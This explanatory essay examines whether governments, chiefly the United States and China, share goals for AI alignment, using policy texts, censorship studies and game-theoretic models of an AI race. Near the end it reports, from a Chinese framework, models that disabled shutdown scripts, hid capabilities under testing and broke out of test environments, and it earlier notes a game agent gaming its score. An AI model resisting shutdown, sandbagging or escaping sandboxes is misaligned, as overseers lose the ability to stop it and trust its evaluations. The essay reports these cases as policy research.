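# Whether governments can agree on what AI should be aligned to, and how to tell if they are converging

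## What it means for governments to share an alignment goal

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, or to act in keeping with what people value. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) traces the field to worries about hypothetical, very capable machines, and adds that systems already in use go wrong too. Governments now buy, regulate and test AI systems and fund research on them, and each of these activities rests on some view, stated or not, of how the systems should behave. It is hard to tell whether governments hold the same view, because "aligned" and "safe" each have several meanings, and an official can use either word without choosing one.

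Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides alignment into the technical problem of building a system that reliably acts on a given value or principle and the normative problem of deciding which values or principles, if any, to build in. The technical problem is hard even when the system serves one person with one simple goal. When researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners, it drove in circles, scoring heavily but never finishing the race. It did what the researchers had told it to do, but not what they meant. Gabriel therefore distinguishes alignment with instructions from alignment with intentions, preferences, interests or values, all of which can differ. For example, a system that follows a user's intentions would help him poison a neighbour, while one that follows values would refuse.

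*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) criticises researchers for mostly picturing one machine serving one operator. When more people are involved, researchers have to specify whom the machine is aligned with. LaCroix addresses this with a framework from economics, in which a principal hands a task to an agent. Problems arise if the agent's objective differs from the principal's, or if the principal cannot see what the agent is doing. Having several principals who want different things adds to the problems. A model can serve one of them well and another badly, so LaCroix considers complete alignment with everybody at once an incoherent idea for complex systems. He also warns that principals share fewer values as their number grows, until only words like justice, fairness and welfare remain, which are too coarse to serve as a system's objective. LaCroix counts regulators among the principals.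 National governments also fit the description, except that they can put their wishes into law.

### Four goals behind one word

A government's alignment goal is what it wants developers to make advanced AI systems do, avoid doing, or answer to. These goals come in four kinds.

A control goal is that AI systems stay under human direction and that people can correct or stop them. A modest version appears in China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 14 obliges a company that discovers illegal output to stop generating it, retrain the model to correct the fault, and report to the authorities. This duty concerns unlawful content rather than machines that resist shutdown, but a company can meet it only if its system can be corrected.

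A harm-prevention goal is that AI should not cause or enable large-scale harm, such as biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Several states have set up safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks. Two of these, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested how useful a Chinese company's new model was for hacking and published the result as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

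A value-content goal concerns which political or moral values a system expresses or respects. Article 4 of the Chinese Measures requires services to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values" and bars content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) directs American agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Even requiring neutrality involves a choice of values, because somebody has to decide which judgements count as dogma and which as fact. The order, for example, singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideological dogma. The Chinese rules bind any generative service offered to the public on the mainland, whereas the American order governs only the state's own purchases and says that Washington should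 hesitate to regulate what private buyers get.

The fourth kind, a strategic goal, is the aim that a particular state or group of states should lead in AI or decide how people use it. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the American preference for industry self-regulation as a way of keeping global leadership. Article 6 of the Chinese Measures encourages independent innovation in algorithms, chips and software platforms. A strategic goal does little to specify how any one system should behave, but it appears in the same documents as the other three kinds, and sometimes under the same word. The translators of a 2025 Chinese standard on generative AI point out that the Chinese term *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". They use "safety" in the standard's title, while the Chinese drafters' own English version uses "security".

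A chat system that refuses to discuss a protest that a government suppressed still satisfies any government's control goal if its operators can correct it or switch it off at will. The refusal doesn't affect harm prevention either, since silence about a protest neither helps nor hinders anyone planning an attack on a power grid. The disagreement is over value content. A Chinese regulator may see the refusal as compliance with Article 4, while an American procurement officer sees a model that fails the test of truthfulness. American officials at CAISI already track this by publishing a "CCP alignment score", the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers match. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English. CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek also listed censorship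 next to security flaws as a possible risk to American national security, which makes censorship relevant to the strategic goal as well.

A chatbot that refused every political question would fail China's standard too. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), companies should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others. Assessors should keep at least 500 test questions that a model should not refuse, on subjects that include China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

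Gabriel's distinction between minimalist and maximalist conceptions of alignment helps to sort the four. A minimalist conception ties AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, while a maximalist one seeks the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world. Control and harm prevention sit near the minimalist end, and governments with opposed ideologies could in principle share them. Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", the general form of the hope that states could pool their research on control and each add its own values afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system learns by maximising a numerical reward. He argues that this suits moral theories about maximising some good better than theories of rights, which rule out certain acts whatever the total. He therefore raises the possibility, without presenting it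 as a finding, that the engineering limits the values a system can be given. Companies in China and the United States do seem able to make their chatbots handle politics quite differently, so the separation may hold better for political content than for the deeper structure of a moral theory.

### The same rule for different reasons

A goal differs from a rule, which requires or forbids an action. A requirement to test models before release is a rule. The Chinese standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk, and at least 90 percent of sampled outputs must be free of all of them. The list of risks begins with violations of the core socialist values, a category that includes subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism and obscenity. A government that cared only about biological weapons could also require a test before release, but its question bank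 might have nothing in common with the Chinese one. The two governments could therefore sign and keep an agreement that developers must test their models before release without agreeing on what the tests are for.

One goal can also produce rules that look unrelated to it. *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Kraus, 2025) describes how the White House budget office turned the American order's two principles into transparency requirements for vendors. Under the order, a company can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions its model receives before any user's question. Another government might demand the same disclosure to learn who can steer the system.

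Models' behaviour raises the same difficulty. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether chatbots help with influence campaigns, finds that Chinese models comply with fewer requests than most Western ones, but warns that this could reflect either detection of harm or political censorship. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these explanations by keeping a political request identical and changing only the country it concerns. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the country was China, which general caution would not explain.

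### Agreement, convergence and compatible aims

Governments agree on a goal when their positions on it are close at a given date, and they converge when the distance between their positions shrinks over time. Either can happen without the other. On a ten-point scale, two governments that move from eight points apart to six have converged but still disagree, while two that have stayed one point apart for a decade agree but have not converged. A single joint text covers only one date, so it can be evidence about agreement but cannot by itself show convergence. Statistical methods can estimate these distances, but any method has to treat the four goals separately. Two governments may move closer on control while moving apart on value content, and an average of the two could show no change.

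Governments can also use similar wording for goals that conflict. If two governments each want to lead the world in AI, they have the same stated goal, but no outcome can satisfy both. Governments that both call for "human control" may have the same conflict if each means control by its own people. A useful check is whether a single outcome would satisfy both sides. Harm prevention goals usually pass, because nearly every government would be satisfied with a world in which, for example, no chatbot helps anyone build a biological weapon.

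Value content is a mixed case, because different countries can use different systems. Article 20 of the Chinese Measures lets the authorities block foreign services that break the rules, and the American order doesn't regulate the private market, so each state could have the chatbots it prefers. This arrangement weakens when models cross borders. Liu and colleagues point out that when a developer trains a restriction into a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, every copy that others download and run has that restriction too. Whether such differences hinder cooperation depends on when common rules are enough without common aims, which game theory can help clarify.

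### Stated aims and revealed aims

A stated aim is what a government says it wants, and a revealed aim is what its spending and conduct suggest it wants. Revealed aims resemble what economists call "revealed preferences", which Gabriel lists among the things a machine might align with. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) collects objections to revealed preferences in people, including that people prefer things that harm them and adapt their preferences to what they can get. These objections also apply to states. For example, a government that spends little on AI safety may not care about it, or may have no money.

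The American order makes truthful AI an obligation in federal purchasing, but directs the budget office to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. The exception could mean that truthfulness ranks below military advantage when the two conflict, or it could reflect that security agencies buy under separate rules anyway, in which case it reveals very little. The text alone isn't enough to establish which reading is right, but a record of what those agencies later bought might be.

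A government's conduct is stronger evidence of its aims when it takes effort or money. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, report that 238 generative AI services completed China's filing process in 2024, and that the internet regulator ran a campaign from April to July 2025 in which companies tightened their filters against political and pornographic content. This took effort from officials and firms, so the stated aim of Article 4 looks real. Spending can still leave an aim unclear. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a £15 million programme named the Alignment Project. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) cites that sum and criticizes researchers in the field for rarely defining values at all. The funding is good evidence that Britain wants progress on the technical problem, but poor evidence about whose values it wants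 the resulting systems to follow.

### Who "the government" is

Phrases like "China wants" and "Washington wants" can mislead because departments within a government may want different things. Seven bodies signed the Chinese Measures, including the internet regulator, the planning commission and the ministries of education, science and public security. The science and police ministries probably don't want exactly the same thing from a chatbot. Under Trump's order, the budget office drafts guidance in consultation with three other offices, and each agency head then adopts procedures. An analyst who compares one country's security ministry with another's science ministry may mistake a difference between departments for a difference between nations.

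A government's position can also change when a new administration takes office. Michigan Public (2025) reported that when Trump signed the order, the White House was planning to revise the AI safety guidelines it had inherited from the Biden administration. Comparing the American position from 2024 with the Chinese position from 2026 would therefore not show how far apart the two governments were at any one time.

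Companies build most of these systems, and in China they also help write the rules. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. According to Pan and Xu, companies also carry out the censorship, while the regulator monitors them and can fine them or shut them down. When Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 percent of prompts, DeepSeek about 36 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The ChatGLM version predates the Measures, which may partly explain its lower rate, but BaiChuan and DeepSeek worked under the same law, yet their rates differed. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

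American models differ among themselves too. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 prominent people and judged how favourable each description was. They found differences between models from different world regions, and also significant differences on progressive values among models from the United States. So no single American model can represent the American government's aims, and a Chinese model is at best an indirect guide to the Chinese government's aims.

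### The order of work

Judging whether governments are converging should begin with naming the goal, since "they both want safe AI" could refer to any of the four goals. The next step is to decide how much agreement the purpose requires. A hotline for AI accidents needs far less than a joint institution that decides how developers train their models. Evidence should be gathered only after these two steps, and it should be of several kinds because each has its own weakness. Official texts and joint declarations show only stated aims, and laws contain rules that may serve more than one goal. Spending and conduct are evidence of revealed aims but can have other explanations, and the behaviour of models depends on companies' decisions as well as governments' aims. The last step is to combine the findings separately for each goal, for named governments and dates, giving most weight to acts that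 a government would be unlikely to take unless it held the aim it professes.

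## When common rules are enough and when common aims are needed

Whether governments need common aims to keep a common rule depends mostly on what each would gain by breaking it. Drivers who keep to the right have no reason to switch sides, whatever they think of the other drivers. Two states that promise to limit their missiles have a harder time keeping their promise, because each would prefer to keep building while the other stops. Stein (1982) built a theory of international cooperation on this difference in *Coordination and collaboration*, and returned to it in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990). He wrote about trade, weapons and air traffic, but the theory rests only on how governments rank the possible outcomes, so it applies to AI too.

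### Rules that keep themselves and rules that don't

Game theorists call an outcome an equilibrium when no party could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. A coordination problem has several equilibria and at least one outcome that everybody wants to avoid, so the parties only need some way of settling on the same equilibrium. In international aviation, one of Stein's examples, flight control centres must always have enough English speakers on duty to direct pilots who don't know the local language. A pilot who flew abroad and shared no language with the controllers would put himself in danger at once, so nobody has to police the rule. Stein reserves "self-enforcing" for cases like this, in which breaking the rule immediately hurts whoever breaks it, without anyone retaliating.

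The parties to a coordination problem can still disagree. At a crossroads both drivers want to avoid a crash, but each would rather go first. A rule that let Cadillacs go before Volkswagens would always favour the same drivers, whereas giving priority to the car on the right lets everyone go first sometimes. Stein expects that if a dissatisfied party breaks such a rule, it will do so openly, to force the others into a different convention. Governments could similarly disagree over whose template to use for reporting AI accidents. They would probably all end up using whichever template was chosen, because a government gains nothing by sending a report that the others can't read.

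In a collaboration problem, each side gains by breaking the rule. The classic case is the prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to cheat, even though both would do better if neither did. A rule therefore has to define cheating, and the parties must be able to detect it quickly. Stein's examples are the SALT accords on nuclear arms between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the International Coffee Agreement, a market-sharing scheme with an elaborate system for monitoring its members. One document can contain rules of both kinds, such as a template for accident reports, which solves a coordination problem, and a duty to send the report even when the accident is embarrassing, which creates a collaboration problem.

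A rule can also move from one kind to the other while its wording stays the same. States used to claim unused radio frequencies and register them with an international board, which worked as long as there was room for everyone. As the number of states grew and the band filled up, some came to prefer broadcasting on a jammed frequency to not broadcasting at all, hoping the other broadcaster would give up. They then demanded planned allocation instead of first come, first served. Their interests had changed, so a convention that had needed no enforcement no longer satisfied them. A rule about AI that governments keep easily today could break down in the same way once keeping it means someone loses a lead.

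### Two governments deciding whether to race

Suppose two governments each choose between restraining their AI developers and letting them race to build the most capable systems. Each values joint restraint at 4 and a joint race at 2. A government that restrains alone gets 0, because it falls behind and still bears the risks of the other's race. A government that races alone gets 3, because it wins but would have preferred that neither raced.

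If a government thinks the other will restrain with probability *p*, it can expect an average of 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when *p* is at least 2/3. A government that is 70 percent sure of the other should restrain (2.8 against 2.7), and one that is 60 percent sure should race (2.4 against 2.6). Joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria, so joint restraint is stable once the governments reach it, but mutual suspicion can keep them racing. A very cautious government, which considers only the worst case, will race whatever *p* is, since racing guarantees it at least 2.

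Stein treats this situation, the assurance game, separately from coordination and collaboration. He holds that the parties need only information, because two governments that know each other's preferences will both choose the outcome that both like best. His example is extradition, where some states have accepted informal promises of reciprocity, while others have wanted a treaty so that they could predict what the other side would do. The 2/3 threshold is therefore how confident a government must be about the other's aims and likely conduct. Evidence that two governments want the same thing can move them from both racing to both showing restraint, without changing what either wants.

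Now suppose that one government prizes winning for its own sake and values racing alone at 5. Racing is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* at every probability from 0 to 1. Even if it were certain that the other would restrain, it would get 5 by racing and 4 by keeping the rule. The other government may still value racing alone at only 3, but it will expect this and race too, since 2 is better than 0. One government's ambition is therefore enough to leave both with 2 when they could have had 4. Stein notes that a pact in such a lopsided case must hold the ambitious government back from its best move and assure the other that it has done so.

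Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If the slogan is taken at face value, the situation would resemble the lopsided case. But a slogan is weak evidence of how a government would weigh winning against joint restraint, and Trump may have meant it for voters or investors.

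An enforceable penalty can change the result without changing the government's ambition. If racing alone brings an expected penalty of 2, its value falls from 5 to 3, and restraint is again the better choice at a probability of 2/3.

| Outcome for a government | Values winning at 3 | Values winning at 5 | Values winning at 5, expected penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
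| It races alone | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restraint pays if the other restrains with probability | 2/3 or more | never | 2/3 or more |

The effect of a penalty depends on when it applies as well as on its size. A penalty of 1 would reduce the value of racing alone to 4, so restraint would only break even, and only if the other side were certain to restrain. A penalty of 3 would lower the threshold to 1/2. But if the penalty applies only to a government that races alone, restraint still requires some trust, because a government that expects the other to race will also race. If the penalty of 2 also applied when both race, a joint race would be worth 0, and restraint would be at least as good as racing whatever the other side did.

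The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. If inspectors would catch half of all violations, the penalty must be 4 to have an expected value of 2. If they would catch one in five, it must be 10, twice what the government thinks winning is worth. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong, so the chance of detection could be low. There is also no world government to impose the penalty. In practice the other parties would have to do it themselves, for example by cutting off trade, and be willing to bear their own share of the losses. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, observes that states can still realise common interests without one, through tacit cooperation, negotiation and regimes, his and Stein's term for arrangements that shape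 how states behave in some field.

Some theorists expect cooperation to emerge without a formal pact when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, because each can punish the others later for cheating. Stein doubts that this works between states. It requires a game with no foreseeable end, but states can disappear, and when the stakes are very high they will not risk being exploited even once. His doubt would apply even more strongly to a race whose winner could dominate everyone else, because the losers might never get a chance to retaliate.

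Enforcement cannot fully replace common aims, because governments have to want the enforcement. The government that values winning at 5 has a reason to accept a penalty on itself, because it prefers the 4 it gets from joint restraint to the 2 it gets from a joint race. That reason disappears if each government cares only about its lead over the other. On the milder payoffs, a government that races alone gets a lead of 3, one that restrains itself alone gets a deficit of 3, and neither leads if both race or both restrain themselves. Racing is then better whatever the other does, and neither side would gain from a pact that replaced a joint race with joint restraint. Stein concludes that parties who seek only relative gain have nothing in common on which to build a regime. Most governments probably care about both their lead and their absolute position, so their interest in a pact depends on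 how much weight each gives to the lead.

Believing that a race is dangerous can deter a government, as a penalty can. Suppose the ambitious government thinks that racing alone has a 40 percent chance of ending in loss of control, an outcome it values at 0. Racing alone is then worth 3 on average, just as it was with the penalty. If the government valued loss of control at −10, a probability of about 13 percent would have the same effect. Rendall and colleagues count loss of control among the dangers that a race poses to all sides, though they acknowledge that its probability is controversial. Two governments could want equally strongly to win and still behave differently because only one takes the danger seriously. Such governments need better evidence about the technology more than they need to reconcile their ambitions.

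Some safety measures don't depend on a pact. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, describes a collaboration problem in which states are tempted to free-ride, benefiting from others' safety research without paying for any, so too little research gets done. But the paper also considers states with enough resources and enough at stake to pay for safety whatever anyone else does. A large country that expects to suffer from AI accidents may, out of self-interest, fund research that protects everybody. It may also keep racing, so it can fund safety while pursuing a strategic goal that nobody else shares.

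### The argument from incomplete rules

The payoff example assumes that both governments know which acts count as restraint. A rule for AI has to define those acts in words, and differing aims can also undo the rule through the way officials interpret those words. Developers build things that the rule's drafters did not foresee, so sooner or later a case comes up that the text does not settle. Officials then decide the case by asking what the rule is for. If two governments adopted the rule for different purposes, their officials will decide the case differently, and as such cases pile up, the two governments will be following different rules with the same wording.

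Two states might both require developers to test every advanced model before release and withhold any that fail. One might have adopted this rule because it fears losing control of AI, and the other because it wants to keep unlawful political content from the public. (Actual testing policies mix their purposes more than this.) At first, both governments would keep the rule without trouble.

Then a developer starts using a new model only inside its own laboratory, where the model writes code and runs experiments. Officials concerned with political content do not count this as a release, because the public never reads the model's output. Officials concerned with control would want the model tested first, because a system that resists correction could do a great deal of damage with that access. Another developer puts a small chatbot on millions of phones. It is too weak to escape anyone's control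 but can produce forbidden opinions, so the content officials insist on a test and the control officials see no need for one. A third developer updates an approved model so that it can run programs unattended, without changing its political answers. The officials disagree again about whether it needs another test.

Neither government has cheated in any of these cases. The text doesn't specify which reading is right, so an inspector would have no violation to report and there would be nothing to penalize. Enforcement can replace a shared aim only where the rule is clear about what the parties must do.

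These disagreements mainly hurt the government that fears loss of control. It was counting on the other government to test for that risk, because an uncontrolled system abroad could cause harm at home. The government that worries about political content is hurt much less when foreign officials ignore the subject, unless its own citizens use the foreign models.

Each step of the argument has exceptions. How quickly technology makes a rule outdated depends partly on how the rule is drafted. A rule that a human must decide on any nuclear launch refers to the weapon and the decision, so most of it still applies when a new generation of models arrives. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021), which proposes cooperation between two camps of AI policy scholars, suggests that policies can last longer if they neither assume further advances in AI nor become obsolete when advances come. But precise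 drafting can also make a rule outdated. A rule that covers only models above a certain size will miss smaller ones that later become just as capable.

Governments can also settle doubtful cases without considering the rule's purpose, either by appointing a joint body to decide them or by agreeing to revise a list of covered systems every year. They would then have to agree on who sits on the body and how it votes, but they may find that easier than agreeing on the rule's purpose. Each government would also have to accept occasional rulings against it to keep the pact.

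Governments with different purposes can also make the same decisions. Both governments in the example would want developers to guard a model's weights against theft, one because thieves could remove the safeguards and the other because they could remove the political restrictions. If a new kind of storage device appeared, officials on both sides would extend the rule to it. The argument is therefore strongest when the rules are broadly worded, the technology they cover is changing quickly, the governments' purposes would lead them to different decisions, and no joint body has the final say.

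### Can governments with different aims keep common rules anyway?

Arms control shows that governments can hold opposed strategic goals and still have common rules. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to prevail over the other, yet they signed and maintained limits on their most important weapons. Stein observes that most arms control pacts have set terms for a controlled build-up rather than reduced arms, as one would expect from states that were still rivals. He also thinks a regime needs no principle behind it, and gives OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, as an example.

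Stix and Maas recount how natural and social scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s developed a new understanding of nuclear deterrence, spread it among American policymakers and kept up links with Soviet scientists. They say this work helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. It helped that American and Soviet officials could follow the same reasoning about what missile defences would do, but their governments did not have to agree about communism or about who should lead the world. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which aimed at global control of atomic weapons, would have required much deeper agreement, and it failed.

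It is less clear how far the precedent extends to AI. Stein is pessimistic about negotiated ends to arms races, and expects arms control to resolve them only when one state will accept a somewhat inferior position. Missiles are also easier to define and count than a model's abilities, so the drafters of arms control agreements left fewer doubtful cases for officials to settle. Arms control is probably a better guide to rules about chips and data centres than to rules about how models behave.

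Another reply draws on constitutional law, where the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for a settlement on what to do among people who disagree about why. Stix and Maas recommend such settlements when the underlying dispute looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent, and they say this approach made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They apply the idea to scholars who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term risks. Both groups might, for example, favour more caution in publishing research that others could misuse, the first to protect vulnerable people now and the second because of what advanced systems might do later.

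Unlike these scholars, a government may gain a great deal by breaking a rule while others keep it. A scholar who backs a joint policy gains little by secretly working against it, and Stix and Maas assume that both camps want responsible AI policy. Leaving the reasons for a rule unstated helps governments to sign, but it doesn't reduce the incentive to cheat, so a collaboration problem would still need monitoring and penalties.

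Stix and Maas also accept much of the argument from incomplete rules. They warn that these settlements can be brittle when AI changes quickly, because the parties never examined the limits of their agreement and may discover them suddenly. They see such settlements as a stopgap, and fear that settling too early could cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. They therefore recommend staying close to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. A statement that developers should ensure responsible AI development leaves the parties without a common policy and makes their differences harder to discuss. This is sound advice for governments too, although named tests go out of date faster than any other part of a rule.

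The political philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus is more demanding. People accept the same principles for a particular subject, but each supports them from a different religious or philosophical starting point. Gabriel considers whether AI could rest on such a consensus, with human rights as a candidate. Some people believe in human rights because they hold life sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have proved useful in promoting welfare. Gabriel accepts these different reasons but objects when the parties mean different things by the principle itself, so that a word such as "fairness" hides their disagreement. He cites Jobin and colleagues (2019), who compared 84 AI ethics documents and found convergence on five principles but substantial differences over what those principles meant and how to apply them. Gabriel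 concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI may be premature.

His distinction between reasons and meanings shows how much governments must agree on to share an aim. One government might want AI to remain correctable because elected ministers must answer for it, and another because the ruling party must stay in charge. When a new kind of system appears, officials in both countries can ask whether people can still stop it, and they will usually reach the same answer. Their shared goal of control is enough to settle most doubtful cases, even though their reasons for it are incompatible. But the two governments will disagree about who may stop a system that operates in both countries.

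Gabriel also asks what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. He thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, would want opportunities for human control. This is some reason to think that the goals of preventing harm and keeping human control could attract wide support. But it is a poor guide to what governments will accept, because each government knows its own position and roughly how much it would lose from restraint, which is little if it has no leading AI companies.

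### Which goals governments must share for which rules

Governments can follow a pure convention, such as a reporting template or an agreed vocabulary for test results, without sharing any of the four goals. They only have to want to avoid confusion. A government would therefore sign up to a convention regardless of what it wants from AI, so signing is almost no evidence of its goals.

A precise prohibition that others can check and punish requires slightly more. The two sides don't need to share values, and their strategic goals may conflict, as the superpowers' did. But both must prefer joint restraint to unrestrained competition, and for AI the most likely reason is a harm-prevention or control goal that both hold at least weakly. If nobody can check or punish violations, their strategic goals must also be compatible. Neither government can value racing alone above joint restraint, and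 each must be fairly sure that the other doesn't.

Governments that take on an open-ended duty, such as keeping advanced AI under human control or preventing serious misuse, need to share the goal that the duty serves. If they don't, their officials will interpret the duty differently as the technology changes, unless the governments accept a joint body's rulings. Their other aims can differ, including which values AI should be aligned to.

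Value-content goals matter once governments build or govern a model together, because somebody then has to decide how it handles political topics. In a joint project, governments would also have to settle who decides how the model is used, and their strategic goals would conflict directly if each wants to lead. Without a joint project, each country can in principle set its own rules for political content. Gabriel doubts that advanced AI will divide cleanly along borders, and compares it to the internet, whose basic design still matters everywhere despite governments' efforts to localise it. If he is right, even governments that want only safety from each other may have to negotiate over the content their models produce.

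## What individual governments say AI should be aligned to

A government's laws, orders and standards are the obvious place to look for its stated goals. Some of these texts bind companies, some bind officials, and some bind nobody. A government risks little by putting a fine-sounding goal in a text that nobody has to obey, so who a text binds matters almost as much as its wording.

Instructions are also better evidence than a preamble, where drafters can mention any worthy aim without requiring anyone to act on it. A text that doesn't mention a goal should be recorded as "silent" on it. For example, a procurement order about political bias wouldn't be expected to cover biological weapons, and the omission doesn't mean that the government is indifferent to them.

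### The United States

The US government's clearest statement about AI values is President Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which sets out two principles. Models must be truth-seeking: they must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be neutral, "nonpartisan tools", and developers may not deliberately write partisan judgements into the outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The order binds federal agencies and applies to companies through their contracts with those agencies. A vendor that breaks the principles and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

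Trump wanted more than the order requires. In a speech reported in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), he claimed that neither Americans nor other countries want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, and encouraged all American companies to reject it. The speech isn't binding, but it states what the President wants from models that the government will never buy, which a coder who read only the order would miss.

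The order of June 2026 deals with AI-assisted hacking. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires security agencies to build a classified test of how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and to select those partners with officials. That part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance for releasing a model.

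This harm-prevention goal is narrow. The order doesn't cover biological weapons or models that resist correction. Its binding duties fall on officials, who must strengthen the defences of government networks and give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the voluntary part works. The agencies had 60 days to design it, and in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent in September, the American advocacy group was still asking the President to publish the result.

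The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more dangers but has less force. Trump and leaders of six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main promises. The companies will monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee will check that the controls work.

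Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that nobody can enforce these promises in court, although Trump called them "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the Accord leaves legislation for later, as something that may make sense over time. The government's position may be getting firmer, though. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports an October interview in which Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's new task force on AI, said developers are responsible when their products hack into websites. The task force is considering whether to make developers report such incidents.

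The plain American statement about human control comes from a technical agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its voluntary framework for managing AI risks lists "the ability to shut down, modify, or have human intervention into systems" among practical approaches to safety, according to The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*. This is essentially a control goal, but neither of Trump's two orders repeats it, so it is better evidence of what federal engineers recommend than of what the White House wants.

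The US government states its strategic goal openly. In the June order, it promises to enhance America's "global AI dominance". GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* describes a July 2025 strategy that treats winning the AI race as an imperative for national security and the economy. The President said the new task force exists to ensure that America "continues to lead the World". At a summit in India, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, spoke of rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). This rejection concerns who makes the rules, and a government can refuse to answer to an international body while still wanting to prevent the same dangers.

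### China

China's binding rules are strictest about content. The 2023 generative AI measures require services offered to the public to uphold the core socialist values, and the 2025 standard sets test questions and pass marks for checking that they do. Officials have since added non-binding guidance on other subjects. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026), by a European office that follows Chinese standards, describes a May 2026 guideline on ethics and safety in AI applications. The guideline is a reference for companies and regulators, and covers personal information, automated decisions, content labels, algorithms and intellectual property.

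The fullest Chinese statement on control is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote under the guidance of the internet regulator. The framework is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it. One of its five principles is "preventing loss of control", under which it calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control.

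The document describes models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to stop, and models that noticed they were being tested and hid what they could do. Other models broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The document concludes that such behaviour makes AI systems harder to operate and interrupt, and safety test results harder to trust. It also warns that AI may improve itself at a speed, and in a direction, that people can neither foresee nor control. Researchers in Britain and California who worry about loss of control describe the problem in much the same way.

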